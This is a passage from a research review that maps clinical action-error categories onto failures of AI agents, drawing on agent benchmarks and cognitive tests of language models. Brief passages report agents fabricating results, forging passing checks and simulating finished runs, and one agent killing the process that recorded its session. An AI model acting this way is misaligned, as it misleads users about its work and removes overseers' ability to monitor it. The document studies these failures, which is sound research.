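They also divided errors by opportunities, much as the NAT's opportunity-adjusted error rate does. Searching takes up more spans than any other stage, but only 2.9% of search spans were faulty. The rate was 60.5% for spans in which the agent settled on a candidate answer and 51.8% for spans in which it wrote the final one. Part of this gap arises because the annotators counted only unsupported or mistaken judgments that affected the answer, not failed searches or tentative guesses. This definition was bound to concentrate errors in the stages where agents commit to an answer. Still, the result gives engineers a reason to add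 a check just before the agent settles on an answer.

### What changes as tasks get longer

Long tasks are difficult to compare with short ones because they usually differ in other ways too. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, therefore lengthened tasks, either by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by combining several separate tasks into one. They measure a task's length by the smallest number of actions that could complete it. For example, buying headphones for under $200 counts as eight actions, even if an agent takes more.

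One study covered more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots by agents using versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. As tasks got longer, success usually fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after only slight lengthening on websites, but tasks with databases and operating systems could be lengthened more before it came. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, success would fall most steeply at the beginning. Longer tasks may therefore make each step riskier, though the drop could also look sharper if the later extensions added more steps than the earlier ones.

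Wang, Bai and colleagues sorted the failed runs into seven categories, and a run can belong to more than one. "Memory limitation" covers information that has dropped out of the agent's context, and "catastrophic forgetting" covers information that is still there but no longer affects what the agent does. In an example of catastrophic forgetting, a shopping agent first filters for new goods, then after a long search puts a renewed item in the cart, even though the instruction is still in its context.

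The researchers conclude that planning and memory failures dominate long tasks. But the two memory categories and false assumptions together made up only 27.5% of failures, so memory was not the main problem overall, though it may matter more in the longest tasks. The labels are also only moderately reliable. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failed runs had a kappa of 0.61. A model judge had a kappa of 0.84 with one human annotator, but this doesn't show that it is more accurate than a second expert, because it may share that annotator's habits.

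*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 realistic computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and emails. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. None of the models compared by task length completed any task that would take a person more than 163 minutes. Agents usually did a good part of the work and then got some essential detail wrong.

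The researchers read the runs to find out why the agents failed, and described five recurring problems: missing information, acting on a screen that has since changed, misunderstanding specialised files, failing to check the result, and losing details gathered earlier. In a purchase-order task, colleagues send chat messages that change the budget and the choice of supplier while the agent is working, but the agent keeps following the old rules. The tested agents spent less than 7% of their activity on recovery and repair, even though they left about four-fifths or more of their tasks incomplete.

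Of the tasks that a person could do in under half an hour, 44.4% were still hard for agents, so length was not the only source of difficulty. One booking site, for example, has a pop-up that people close easily, but it keeps moving, so the close button is somewhere else by the time the agent clicks.

*OSWORLD 2.0* also notes, for each difficulty built into a task, such as conflicting records, whether the agent handled it, failed because of it, or never faced it. These categories are useful for counting opportunities. The NAT has no equivalent of the last one, so its adjusted rates of commission errors are too low for patients who omit many steps.

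### Lists without a theory of action

The 2026 studies build on two lists of errors from 2025. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) labelled 841 errors in 148 runs and sorted them into reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution. About 42% were badly formatted output or failures to follow instructions. That share may be inflated because the researchers added length limits and other constraints to some prompts to provoke errors. The best model correctly identified both the type and location of the errors only 11% of the time. The other list, MAST, by Cemri and colleagues, covers systems of several agents working together. Deshpande and colleagues note that it includes only reasoning and coordination errors.

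In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) analysed 385 faults that developers had reported and fixed in 40 open-source projects, and grouped them into 34 types. The most common root causes were data in a form the receiving program didn't expect (28.0%) and changes in other software the project relied on (21.9%). The researchers also surveyed 145 developers, and 83.8% said the 34 types covered the faults they had met. This is good evidence that developers find the types relevant. But many of these faults lie in the software around the model, and a scorer who looked only for missing or misplaced steps would see their effects without learning the cause.

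These lists came from reading runs, from earlier papers and from what developers need to repair. Wang, Feng and colleagues, for example, had models explain each error in their own words, then grouped the explanations into 18 kinds. Wang, Bai and colleagues are a partial exception, because they borrowed from failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to list the ways a product or process might fail, and linked their categories to an agent's cycle of observing, planning and acting. This helps organise the failures but doesn't explain why an agent chooses one action over another, so it can't predict which errors a particular disturbance will cause, whereas Botvinick and Plaut's network did so for interruptions.

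Without a shared theory, each team has to draw its own boundaries between categories, so their percentages are hard to compare. Memory accounts for only 1.2% of the errors that Rahman and colleagues classified. Their codebook has an entry for information that is in the context but that the agent fails to retrieve, and the judge never used it. That entry is very close to what Wang, Bai and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting, which they list among the main causes of failure. The agents in the two studies may not have differed much. Rahman and colleagues' codebook also has entries for ignoring earlier evidence, under reasoning, and for ignoring a constraint, under planning. A judge could easily have put the shopping agent's renewed item in either. The two studies also count different things, since one classifies wrong steps and the other failed runs.

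The clinical categories also began as descriptions. Explanations came later, when psychologists disrupted their coffee-making programs in known ways. Researchers could similarly remove one line from an agent's context, or change one instruction, and record which kinds of error become more common.

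## Which clinical categories appear in agents' runs?

Engineers' lists of agent errors include close matches for omissions, order errors, perseverations, object substitutions and action additions, but not for capture errors. Most of these match the clinical categories only in form. Perseveration is the only category that researchers have studied by removing information from an agent and measuring how its errors changed. They found more than one cause.

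The codebook that Rahman and colleagues applied to software and terminal runs allows the most detailed comparison. The shares of individual kinds of error are unreliable, but the total for each family of errors limits how large they can be. Memory errors make up 1.2% of all errors, so no single kind of memory error can exceed that. Flawed strategy is the most common kind of error overall and belongs to the planning family (24.0%), so any other kind of planning error can make up at most half of that family, or 12% of all errors. Invalid commands and repeated actions are the two most common kinds in the action family (45.1%), so any other kind of action error can make up at most a third of that family, or 15% of all errors.

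| Clinical category | Closest codebook entries | Limit on share of all errors | Likeness to patients' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Skipped a step; missing setup; premature "done"; forgot a sub-goal | 12%; 6.9%; 2.7%; 1.2% | Form, with several causes |
| Order error | Actions out of order | 15% | Form |
| Perseveration (retrying a failed action) | Repeated same action | 24%, and one of the commonest kinds | Form |
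| Perseveration (redoing a finished action) | Lost progress track | 1.2% | Form, and possibly cause |
| Object substitution | Wrong target; confused entities | 15%; 1.2% | Form, and sometimes perhaps cause |
| Capture error | None (nearest is "drifted off task") | 12% | Possibly cause |
| Action addition | Scope creep | 12% | Form |

### Omissions and order errors

Clinicians record an omission whenever a required step never happens. Engineers tend to split omissions by their presumed cause, so two studies that count omissions may be counting different failures. In Rahman and colleagues' codebook, "skipped a step" means that the plan left out something necessary, which is a planning error. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, uses its omission label only for subtasks that the agent planned but never attempted, which are slips.

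In one run that passed its final check, an agent made up a result instead of computing it. A clinical scorer would record the missing calculation as an omission but would have nowhere to record the invented result.

Agents leave out different things at different stages of a run. Rahman and colleagues found that errors involving tools and the environment, such as skipping an installation, fell from 14% of errors in the first third of a run to about 3% in the last third. Termination errors, such as declaring a task done too soon, reached about 6% in the last third, although they can hardly occur earlier. People with mild memory problems also make more errors towards the end of a task, perhaps because they gradually forget their goals. If agents did the same, their memory errors should increase too, but these stayed rare throughout. This is only weak evidence against a shared cause, because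 the judges may have classified forgotten goals as planning or reasoning errors.

*Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) was an early attempt to score such errors automatically. It had language models plan household tasks, and counted missing, extra and misordered steps. It expressed the goals in linear temporal logic, a notation that can specify what must become true and in what order, so that a program could find the errors. But it represented each home as a set of objects and the relations between them, so the models never had to see or handle anything. The scores are for models from 2024 and are now of historical interest only.

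Later benchmarks extend this approach. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) has one label for a step that needs results the agent doesn't yet have, and another for trying to finish with intermediate steps missing. *StepBench* (2026) covers 6,885 procedures, and its tests include choosing the missing step in a sequence and spotting a step from a different procedure. These tests are like asking a patient to describe how to make tea. If an agent scores well, it is less likely to have omitted a step because it didn't know it, but the score doesn't show that the agent will carry out the steps. The patient HG knew what every object was for and still could not make tea reliably. Models are also poor at noticing when someone else leaves out a step. In *HelpMeOut*, the language models scored at most 0.22 at confirming omissions at the end of a household task.

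*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a run that illustrates an order error. The agent, running the small open model Qwen3-8B, had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool found the next unvisited server, and another marked a server as visited. The agent found a server but did not mark it. It later searched again from the same place and got the same server, then immediately searched a third time with the same result. It marked the server only later.

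Marking the server late is an order error, and the searches in between are perseverations. If the run had ended before the agent marked the server, the same lapse would have been an omission. Patients' scores have the same ambiguity. The agent's errors resemble patients' errors in form, but the run doesn't show whether the agent forgot to mark the server, misunderstood the search tool or thought the server was already marked.

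### Retrying a failed action and redoing a finished one

Rahman and colleagues' entry "repeated same action" covers running a failed action again without a meaningful change, as when an agent keeps issuing a command the terminal has rejected. Someone who sugars the coffee twice makes a different error, because the first spoonful worked. That error matches "lost progress track", which covers repeating steps that are already complete. This entry belongs to the memory family, which contains only 86 of the 6,967 errors. In software and terminal work, agents seem to retry failures far more often than they redo finished steps.

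Retrying a rejected command and redoing finished work need different explanations. An agent that retries usually has the rejection in its context, so it has failed to learn from the result. Retrying can also be sensible, for example when a busy server may respond a minute later. An agent that redoes finished work may no longer have any record of doing it.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, give a formal definition of a step loop. They write nₜ for the step at position t and compare two neighbouring blocks of k steps:

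A = (nₜ₋ₖ, …, nₜ₋₁) and B = (nₜ, …, nₜ₊ₖ₋₁)

A run contains a step loop if a block of k steps is followed immediately by another block of k steps that repeats it in meaning, without visible progress. A language model checks for this by comparing the purpose, action and result of the steps in matching positions. With k = 2, opening a file, running a test, opening the file and running the test again would count if nothing had changed. Because the blocks must be adjacent, the definition misses the repetition when someone adds sugar, then cream, then sugar again. The test set can't be used to estimate how common loops are, because it contains roughly equal numbers of each kind of planted failure.

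Chen and colleagues use a stricter rule that needs no judge. A step is a repeat if the agent made the same call with the same arguments at any earlier point and got exactly the same result:

sₜ = 1 if (aₜ, oₜ) = (aᵢ, oᵢ) for some i < t, and 0 otherwise

Here, a is the call and o is the result. This rule catches both repeated searches in the server run. With k = 1, the definition based on adjacent blocks would catch only the third search, because other work separated the first two searches.

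The stricter rule is suited to counting wasted steps, but it can miss repetitions that cost money. If an agent charges a customer twice and the billing service returns a new receipt number each time, the results differ, so the second charge doesn't count as a repeat. The rule leaves out calls whose results differ because many repeated calls are useful. In the untrained Qwen3-8B agent, 29.9% of repeated calls returned new information.

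### Losing the record and failing to use it

If agents repeat themselves because a summary has dropped the record of what they did, removing a record should cause repetition. Chen and colleagues tested this at 300 points in runs on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into tasks with tools. At each point they sampled the agent's next action eight times with its most recent completed call and the result in the context, and eight times with both deleted. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was deleted.

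Whole runs followed the same pattern. Qwen3-8B looped at least once in 29.0% of runs with its full history. This rose to 57.3% when the software summarised older material beyond 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), and to 64.7% with half that limit. Both Qwen3-8B and the coffee-making network repeat a finished step after losing the information that they had done it, so the errors are alike in cause as well as in form.

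But missing records explain only some of the loops, because an agent can evidently have a record and fail to use it. In 25.2% of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. Summaries that included an explicit ledger of past actions didn't help either, and 62.7% of the runs with such summaries contained loops.

Newer and larger models also loop. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite looped in 34.0% of runs with its full history and in 47.1% of runs when the software summarised it. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least with its full history, but its rate rose 2.9-fold with summaries. Part of these increases may reflect the choice of runs, because only the longer runs triggered a summary. The researchers also set the Gemini limit at 1,400 tokens, far below what such models can handle, so the rates are a poor guide to how often agents loop in ordinary use.

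Runs with loops fail more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. Hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures, so Chen and colleagues' training experiment is more informative. They trained models to prefer the action that had eventually broken a loop over the action that had continued it. In Qwen3-32B, the share of runs with loops fell from 38.5% to 12.9%, and task success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. In Qwen3-8B, the share of runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but task success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%.

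Most of the smaller model's loops, then, seem to have happened because it was stuck. At points where the untrained model had looped, the trained one was also much more likely to declare the task finished (24.0% against 3.6%). Training may have turned some perseverations into premature endings, which a clinician would score as omissions. If so, the same difficulty produced different kinds of error before and after training.

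### When the history itself causes errors

A long record can also encourage repetition. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent playing Pokémon that tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, although the model could accept more than a million. The report calls this observation anecdotal. The agent seems to have copied from its long record, whereas the agent in Chen and colleagues' experiment repeated itself because a record was missing.

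*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested a related effect by planting errors in models' histories. The models had to keep a running total. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number in a list that stayed in its context, and added the number to the total. The researchers thus supplied both the plan and the knowledge. They scored each addition against the total from the previous turn, even if that total was wrong, so an old error did not automatically make a new answer wrong.

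They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after 100 turns with an error-free history, but they too became less accurate as the researchers added errors. A likely explanation is that language models learn to continue the patterns in a text, so wrong sums in the history make further wrong sums more likely.

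Sinha and colleagues changed only the history, so the errors they planted in it must have caused the extra ones. Rahman and colleagues' clusters of errors could not establish causation.

The effect did not appear in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, which stayed accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Hiding older turns also reduced the effect in models that did not reason, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on earlier turns. Most strong agents now reason before acting, so self-conditioning may matter less than it did in 2025. Sinha and colleagues' overall scores are also dated. In their main test, without reasoning, the best of the smaller models fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

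They also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 48% of failures in ALFWorld (household tasks in text), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (general research questions) resembled self-conditioning. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. A bad plan can produce the same pattern, so these figures are better treated as estimates of how often agents repeated mistakes than of how often self-conditioning caused the failure.

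### Wrong objects, habits and extra actions

Object substitution has two likely matches in Rahman and colleagues' codebook. "Wrong target" means performing the right kind of operation on the wrong file, path or other item. "Confused entities" means mixing up items such as files or versions. The shopping agent that was told to buy new goods but put a renewed item in the cart made an error of the same form.

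The cause is harder to establish because an agent often can't see all the objects. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks, separates cases in which the agent never discovered an object from cases in which it had the object in memory but retrieved the wrong information. In some tasks in *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026), the preferred vegetable, lettuce, is in one room and tomato is in another, so an agent that never looks in the first room may bring the tomato. A patient who pours milk into the sugar bowl has both the bowl and the mug in plain view, so the similarity goes beyond the outward action only when the agent knew about the right object and still used the wrong one.

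Capture errors have no entry of their own, probably because an annotator who sees one run cannot tell which actions are habitual. "Drifted off task" covers the departure from the goal but doesn't require the agent to switch to a familiar routine. The nearest documented case is the Pokémon agent, which fell back on actions it had already performed many times. The cause may also be similar, since practice made the coffee-making network slip into its more common task. However, practice changed the network's connections, while the agent's repeated actions were stored in its context.

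A direct test for capture errors would keep the instruction the same and vary how often a competing routine appears, either in the model's training or earlier in the run. If agents followed the routine instead of the instruction more often as the routine became more frequent, the term "capture error" would fit.

Action additions fall under "scope creep", which covers work outside the task, and under an *Agent-Diff* label that includes unrequested embellishments. In one of Rahman and colleagues' runs, the agent killed the process that was recording its session, and the run still counted as solved. That action wasn't part of the task, so it matches the clinical definition. But a patient who eats the cheese meant for the sandwich seems to be responding to the food, whereas many of the agents' unnecessary actions had a purpose. They came late in long runs, when the agents deleted files or freed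 resources to keep going.

### People and agents playing the same games

Most comparisons between people and agents use different tasks and labels for each. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) applied the same labels to both on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. They asked 64 people to think aloud while playing 25 games. They then compared 144 successful human runs with 119 successful runs by language models, which had software to help them remember, model the game or plan.

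The researchers counted false beliefs about how a game works, plans that failed to reach their goal, and execution errors, in which the player's input differed from what the player intended. The rates per run below follow from their counts.

| Error | People: count (per run) | People: corrected | Agents: count (per run) | Agents: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 15 (0.1) | 73% | 593 (5.0) | 76% |
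| Failed plan | 1,002 (7.0) | 91% | 822 (6.9) | 89% |
| Execution error | 136 (0.9) | 99% | 7 (0.06) | 6 of 7 |

People and agents had almost the same number of failed plans per run. People made about 16 times as many execution errors, while agents had almost 50 times as many recorded false beliefs.

The difference in false beliefs is probably exaggerated. Liu and colleagues point out that agents write down their conclusions in reasoning, code and notes, where an annotator can check them, while people don't voice every thought. People also said 79 times that they did not understand a rule, without offering an explanation, compared with 29 times for agents, and admitting confusion does not commit a player to a false belief. The comparison also covers only successful runs, so it leaves out the false beliefs that made a player fail.

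The difference in execution errors needs similar care. One participant clicked just outside a button, which is more a problem of aim than of sequence. People also took about 950 actions per run, so their 136 execution errors are roughly one per 1,000 actions. A fair comparison would also divide the agents' errors by their number of actions.

A more basic difference from clinical tests is that ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games on purpose. Slips are typical of familiar routines, which people can carry out while thinking about something else, so the results don't show that agents rarely slip in routine work. Several agent codebooks have an entry for actions that contradict the agent's stated intention, and Bi and colleagues' version of this entry includes both missing and substituted actions.

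### Errors outside the clinical categories

Clinical score sheets have no category for false beliefs. The tasks and objects are familiar, so the patient has little to be wrong about. But an agent has to find out what is installed on a computer, what a file contains and whether a command worked. Rahman and colleagues' codebook has separate entries for false assumptions, invented facts, believing in a result that the output does not support, and remembering a step that never happened. Most of these entries are in the reasoning, perception, and tool and environment families. Together, these families make up 19.2% of all errors, though not every error in them is a false belief.

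Flawed strategies, the most common kind of error in the codebook, don't fit the clinical categories either. Clinicians choose tasks whose steps almost everyone knows, so they can treat a departure from those steps as a failure to carry them out. Many agent tasks have no agreed sequence of steps, and much of the job is working out what to do. A scorer could label each action that follows from a bad strategy as an omission or an addition, but the labels wouldn't show that a single decision led to all of them.

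The clinical categories also leave out fabricated results. Rahman and colleagues found agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks where no automatic check would expose them. Some patients with memory disorders confabulate, meaning they sincerely report events that never happened, but the NAT scores what patients do, not what they report. A test for agents would have to score reports too, because the report is often what the user asked for.

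Some clinical categories have little or no counterpart in agents that work through text. Spatial estimation errors, such as tearing off too little foil, have no obvious match in a terminal. Gesture errors are at best loosely similar to using the right command with the wrong options. These categories fit robots better. *When Robots Do the Chores* sorted 301 failed checklist items and found that execution was the hardest part of the work, especially handling objects. Tool omission, however, applies easily to text agents. Just as a patient may spread butter with a finger, an agent may answer without calling the tool it needed, which *Agent Planning Benchmark* uses as an example of a premature conclusion.

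Microslips, errors that a patient begins but stops in time, such as reaching for the wrong object, are also hard to apply to text agents, because no visible movement precedes a command. The nearest equivalent would be when an agent proposes the wrong command in its written reasoning and corrects it before acting. A scorer could count these corrections only in runs that include the reasoning.

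## What have neuropsychological tests shown when given to language models?

A failed run on a long task usually has several possible causes, so some researchers give language models short psychological tests designed to isolate one ability. Two of these concern the control of action. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a hidden rule changes and the scorer counts how often a person keeps following the old one. In the Stroop task, people have to hold back a strong habit. Models' results on both depend heavily on the test's format and on whether the model can work through the problem before answering.

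### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

In the card test, the participant sees four cards, each with one to four identical shapes in a single colour, and matches a new card to one of them. The rule may be colour, shape or number. The examiner says only whether each match was right, and changes the rule without warning after a run of correct matches, usually ten. A perseverative error is a match that follows the old rule. Most perseverations in the NAT involve an unneeded action, but this error doesn't, because every new card needs a match.

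*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) gave a 64-card version to 30 healthy adults and three models. The cards were presented as images or text, and the models either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first. The table gives average results for the adults and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the three models.

| Participant and condition | Rules completed | Perseverative errors | Other errors |
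|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.73 | 6.87 | 2.80 |
| Claude, text, reasoning first | 5.00 | 6.30 | 2.00 |
| Claude, images, reasoning first | 4.80 | 7.20 | 2.20 |
| Claude, text, answering at once | 0.50 | 15.90 | 22.90 |
| Claude, images, answering at once | 0.10 | 3.10 | 24.50 |

A count of perseverative errors means little without the number of rules completed. Claude made the fewest of these errors in its worst condition, because it hardly ever learned a rule that it could then persist with. In its best condition, it made 6.3 errors over five rule changes, or about 1.3 per change. Roughly one error per change is unavoidable, because the first sign of a change is a failed match.

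*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, by de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), reports much worse results for six open models that answered without reasoning. Each model sorted 102 cards under 30 versions of the prompt. The models were right on 27% to 44% of cards, while people typically manage 70% to 80%. Perseverative errors made up 31% to 50% of all answers, but some of these were probably guesses, because a model that picked one of the three rules at random would follow the previous rule about a third of the time. Gemma 2 9B came close to this, with 27% correct answers, 36% perseverative errors and 36% other errors. Qwen2 7B made 50% perseverative errors and only 6% other errors, so it seems to have mostly followed either the current rule or the previous one.

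In the published version, *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) also tried prompts that spelled out a strategy, such as choosing a different rule after the word "incorrect", but all the models still scored well below people. The models could repeat a list of 50 digits almost perfectly, so a small memory span is unlikely to explain the result. Two small reasoning models did better on a test of attention but not on card sorting, which suggests that reasoning helps only when the model is good enough at it.

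Newer models find the card test much easier. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 11 people. Their rule changed after five correct matches in a row, and their score rewards finding each rule quickly:

S = (1/N) × Σ(5/gᵢ)

N is the number of rules, and gᵢ is the number of guesses a participant needed to complete rule i. An unfinished rule adds nothing to the score. Someone who needs seven guesses for every rule scores 5/7, or about 0.71. People averaged 0.78, or 0.84 when they could see their earlier moves. The models could always see theirs. When the cards were presented as text, the best models matched or exceeded people's scores.

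Weaker models given images mostly went wrong after they had found the right rule. They either stopped following it or went back to a rule that feedback had already excluded. Haznitrama and colleagues count any return to an excluded rule as perseverative, whereas Hao and colleagues count only returns to the rule that was correct before the change, so the two sets of perseveration figures aren't comparable.

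### Tools that stop working without warning

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted card sorting into a task closer to an agent's work. In the main experiment, an agent arranged meetings over 90 turns and had three groups of tools for finding a free time. The groups did the same job, but only one worked at any moment, and a failed call returned only a failure message. Group A worked for the first 15 turns, then group B did. After turn 40, Ye split each session into three copies. Group B kept working in the first, group A replaced it in the second, and group C, which had never worked before, replaced it in the third. The first copy provided a baseline for how often the agent made errors without a second switch.

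The table gives the share of turns after that split in which the agent never called the working group. Ye ran 16 sessions per model.

| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6% | 25% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19% | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 13% |

An agent stuck on group B would miss A as often as C, but only DeepSeek-V4-Pro came close to that pattern. The other three had little trouble returning to A and much more trouble with C, so they seem to have been slow to adopt tools that had never worked for them. Ye counts a return to the old group as perseveration only if the agent had settled on that group before the change, and some agents never settled on one group.

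No session was long enough for the software to summarise its history, so the agents still had a record of every failed call. Their errors therefore can't have come from a lost record, whereas Chen and colleagues caused some loops by deleting one.

Ye's main score can be low even when an agent completes every task. It multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change, so an agent that always calls the working group and one other gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 over two changes. GPT-5.5 behaved much like this. It scored 0.27 when A started working again, yet it completed all of its turns. The unnecessary calls added time and expense but also protected it from failure.

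Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but the other two models' scores barely changed. Because one sentence of advice removed most of the problem for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they probably could already switch but were following a different policy. A reminder doesn't usually stop patients with frontal damage from perseverating on the card test.

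### Naming the colour of a word

In the Stroop task, a person shown the word "red" printed in blue has to say "blue". Because reading is so automatic, people slow down and sometimes say "red" instead. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes how damage to the prefrontal cortex makes these mismatched items disproportionately hard.

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, found that models also fail the task as the list of words gets longer. According to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, a release about the published study, GPT-4o named the colours of 91% of mismatched words correctly with five words, 57% with ten and 15% with forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to twenty words but fell to 24% at forty. When a list mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones dropped to nearly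 zero. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results.

In the control conditions, the models read the words almost perfectly, and Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports that they also named the colours of rows of Xs almost perfectly. They could therefore see the colours and keep their place in a list, so the conflict between word and colour caused the errors.

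Patel attributes the failure to transformers having no mechanism that lets a goal suppress a strong habit. But some of the models wrote code to read the colours, and they usually solved the task perfectly when they ran it. Patel told Dolan that this avoids the test, much as a person might blur their vision to stop reading. The objection is fair if the aim is to study the model's attention. An engineer would care more about whether the agent gets the colours right, and most agents can run code.

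The effect also appears without images. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open models a version in which a written label replaced the ink. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% on matching items to 55.5% on mismatched ones, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. On mismatched items, the models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, and people did so 4.2% of the time.

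This looks like a capture error, in which a habit of reading displaces the instruction. But *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) complicates that explanation. Conflict between word and colour lowered accuracy in that study too, but 37 of the 43 models did about equally well at reading the word and naming the colour. In people, the conflict disturbs colour naming far more than reading, which is the main reason to think reading is the habit. A model that does equally well at both may just be unsure which of the two features to report.

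### Stating a rule and breaking it

The news release about the Stroop study includes a conversation in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a picture of ten mismatched words and no instructions. It identified the Stroop task and listed the colours, but got three of the ten wrong. Similarly, some people with frontal-lobe damage understand a requirement and can repeat it, yet act as though it didn't apply, which the psychologist John Duncan called goal neglect.

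Researchers who study language models call the nearest equivalent the knowing-doing gap. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured it with a simple gambling game in which the model, Gemma 2 27B, chose among buttons that paid random amounts around different averages. The model had to score each button by combining its average payout so far with a bonus if it had seldom been tried, then press the button with the highest score. It identified the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time.

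Schmied and colleagues also came close to a direct test for capture errors. They gave models a history of random choices and then repeated one action up to 100 times. As the repetitions increased, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, came to choose the repeated action 96% of the time, however low its reward, compared with only 14% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Since the researchers controlled the history, the repetitions must have caused the smaller model's behaviour. Larger models may be much less prone to this kind of capture, though repeating a single action is a far simpler habit than a sequence such as making coffee.

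Later tests suggest that the gap between knowing and acting depends on the model and on whether it reasons first. In *PaperGuide* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found the right button in only 13.7% of steps in a similar game and pressed it in 41.6% of those, so its main problem was not knowing what to do. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared models' judgments about whether a task needed a tool with whether they then called one. It measured the gap as the share of cases in which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. This gap was 42.6 percentage points for one version of Qwen3-235B that answered without reasoning and only 2.0 for a version that reasoned first.

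Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked inside a model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a small maze drawn in text. They estimated where the model's internal activity implied it was, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. They then defined the gap as

R = maxₐ E[V(a)] − E[V(a*)]

Here V(a) is the value of the position that move a leads to, a* is the move the model made, and E averages over the positions the model might believe it is in. R is zero when the model makes the best move according to its own beliefs and preferences. R averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after reasoning. Reasoning therefore brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs, even though the estimates of its position became less precise. These values are rough because the inferred preferences predicted only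 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

In three failures that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting that the way was blocked. But they had asked about the wall in a separate query, which may have prompted the model to work out something it hadn't considered when choosing its move. The same problem arises with a patient who states a rule correctly only when the examiner asks.

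The maze study also raises a problem for identifying slips by comparing an agent's written plan with its actions, because the plan may describe a choice the model has already made. The model's preferred move usually settled about halfway through its reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the researchers could identify the point at which the model committed to a move in writing, its preference had almost always settled earlier, typically by more than 500 tokens.

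An agent can also do badly because it lacked information it needed. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a long-horizon test, compares each agent with a reference policy that has only the information available to the agent. If the reference policy also had access to hidden facts, an agent's lack of information would look like a failure to act.

### Damaging a model to imitate patients

Researchers can also damage a model and compare its errors with patients' errors, as Botvinick and Plaut did with their coffee-making network. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) damaged a general-purpose model, LLaVA 1.6, and compared its errors with those of 278 people with aphasia, a loss of language after a stroke. The patients had named 175 pictures, and their answers fell into seven categories, including correct answers, related words such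 as "moth" for a butterfly, invented words and no response.

The researchers damaged one of the model's 40 layers at a time by multiplying some of its weights by random numbers:

w′ = w × (1 + ε), where ε ~ N(0, σ²)

They tested 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units affected and strength of the noise σ, running each one 50 times. For 79.5% of patients, at least one combination reproduced the patient's profile in all seven categories, to within the amount patients' scores vary between tests. For 97.8%, at least one matched six or more categories. The main mismatch was that the model produced words that sound like the right one, such as "buttercup" for "butterfly", much less often than patients did.

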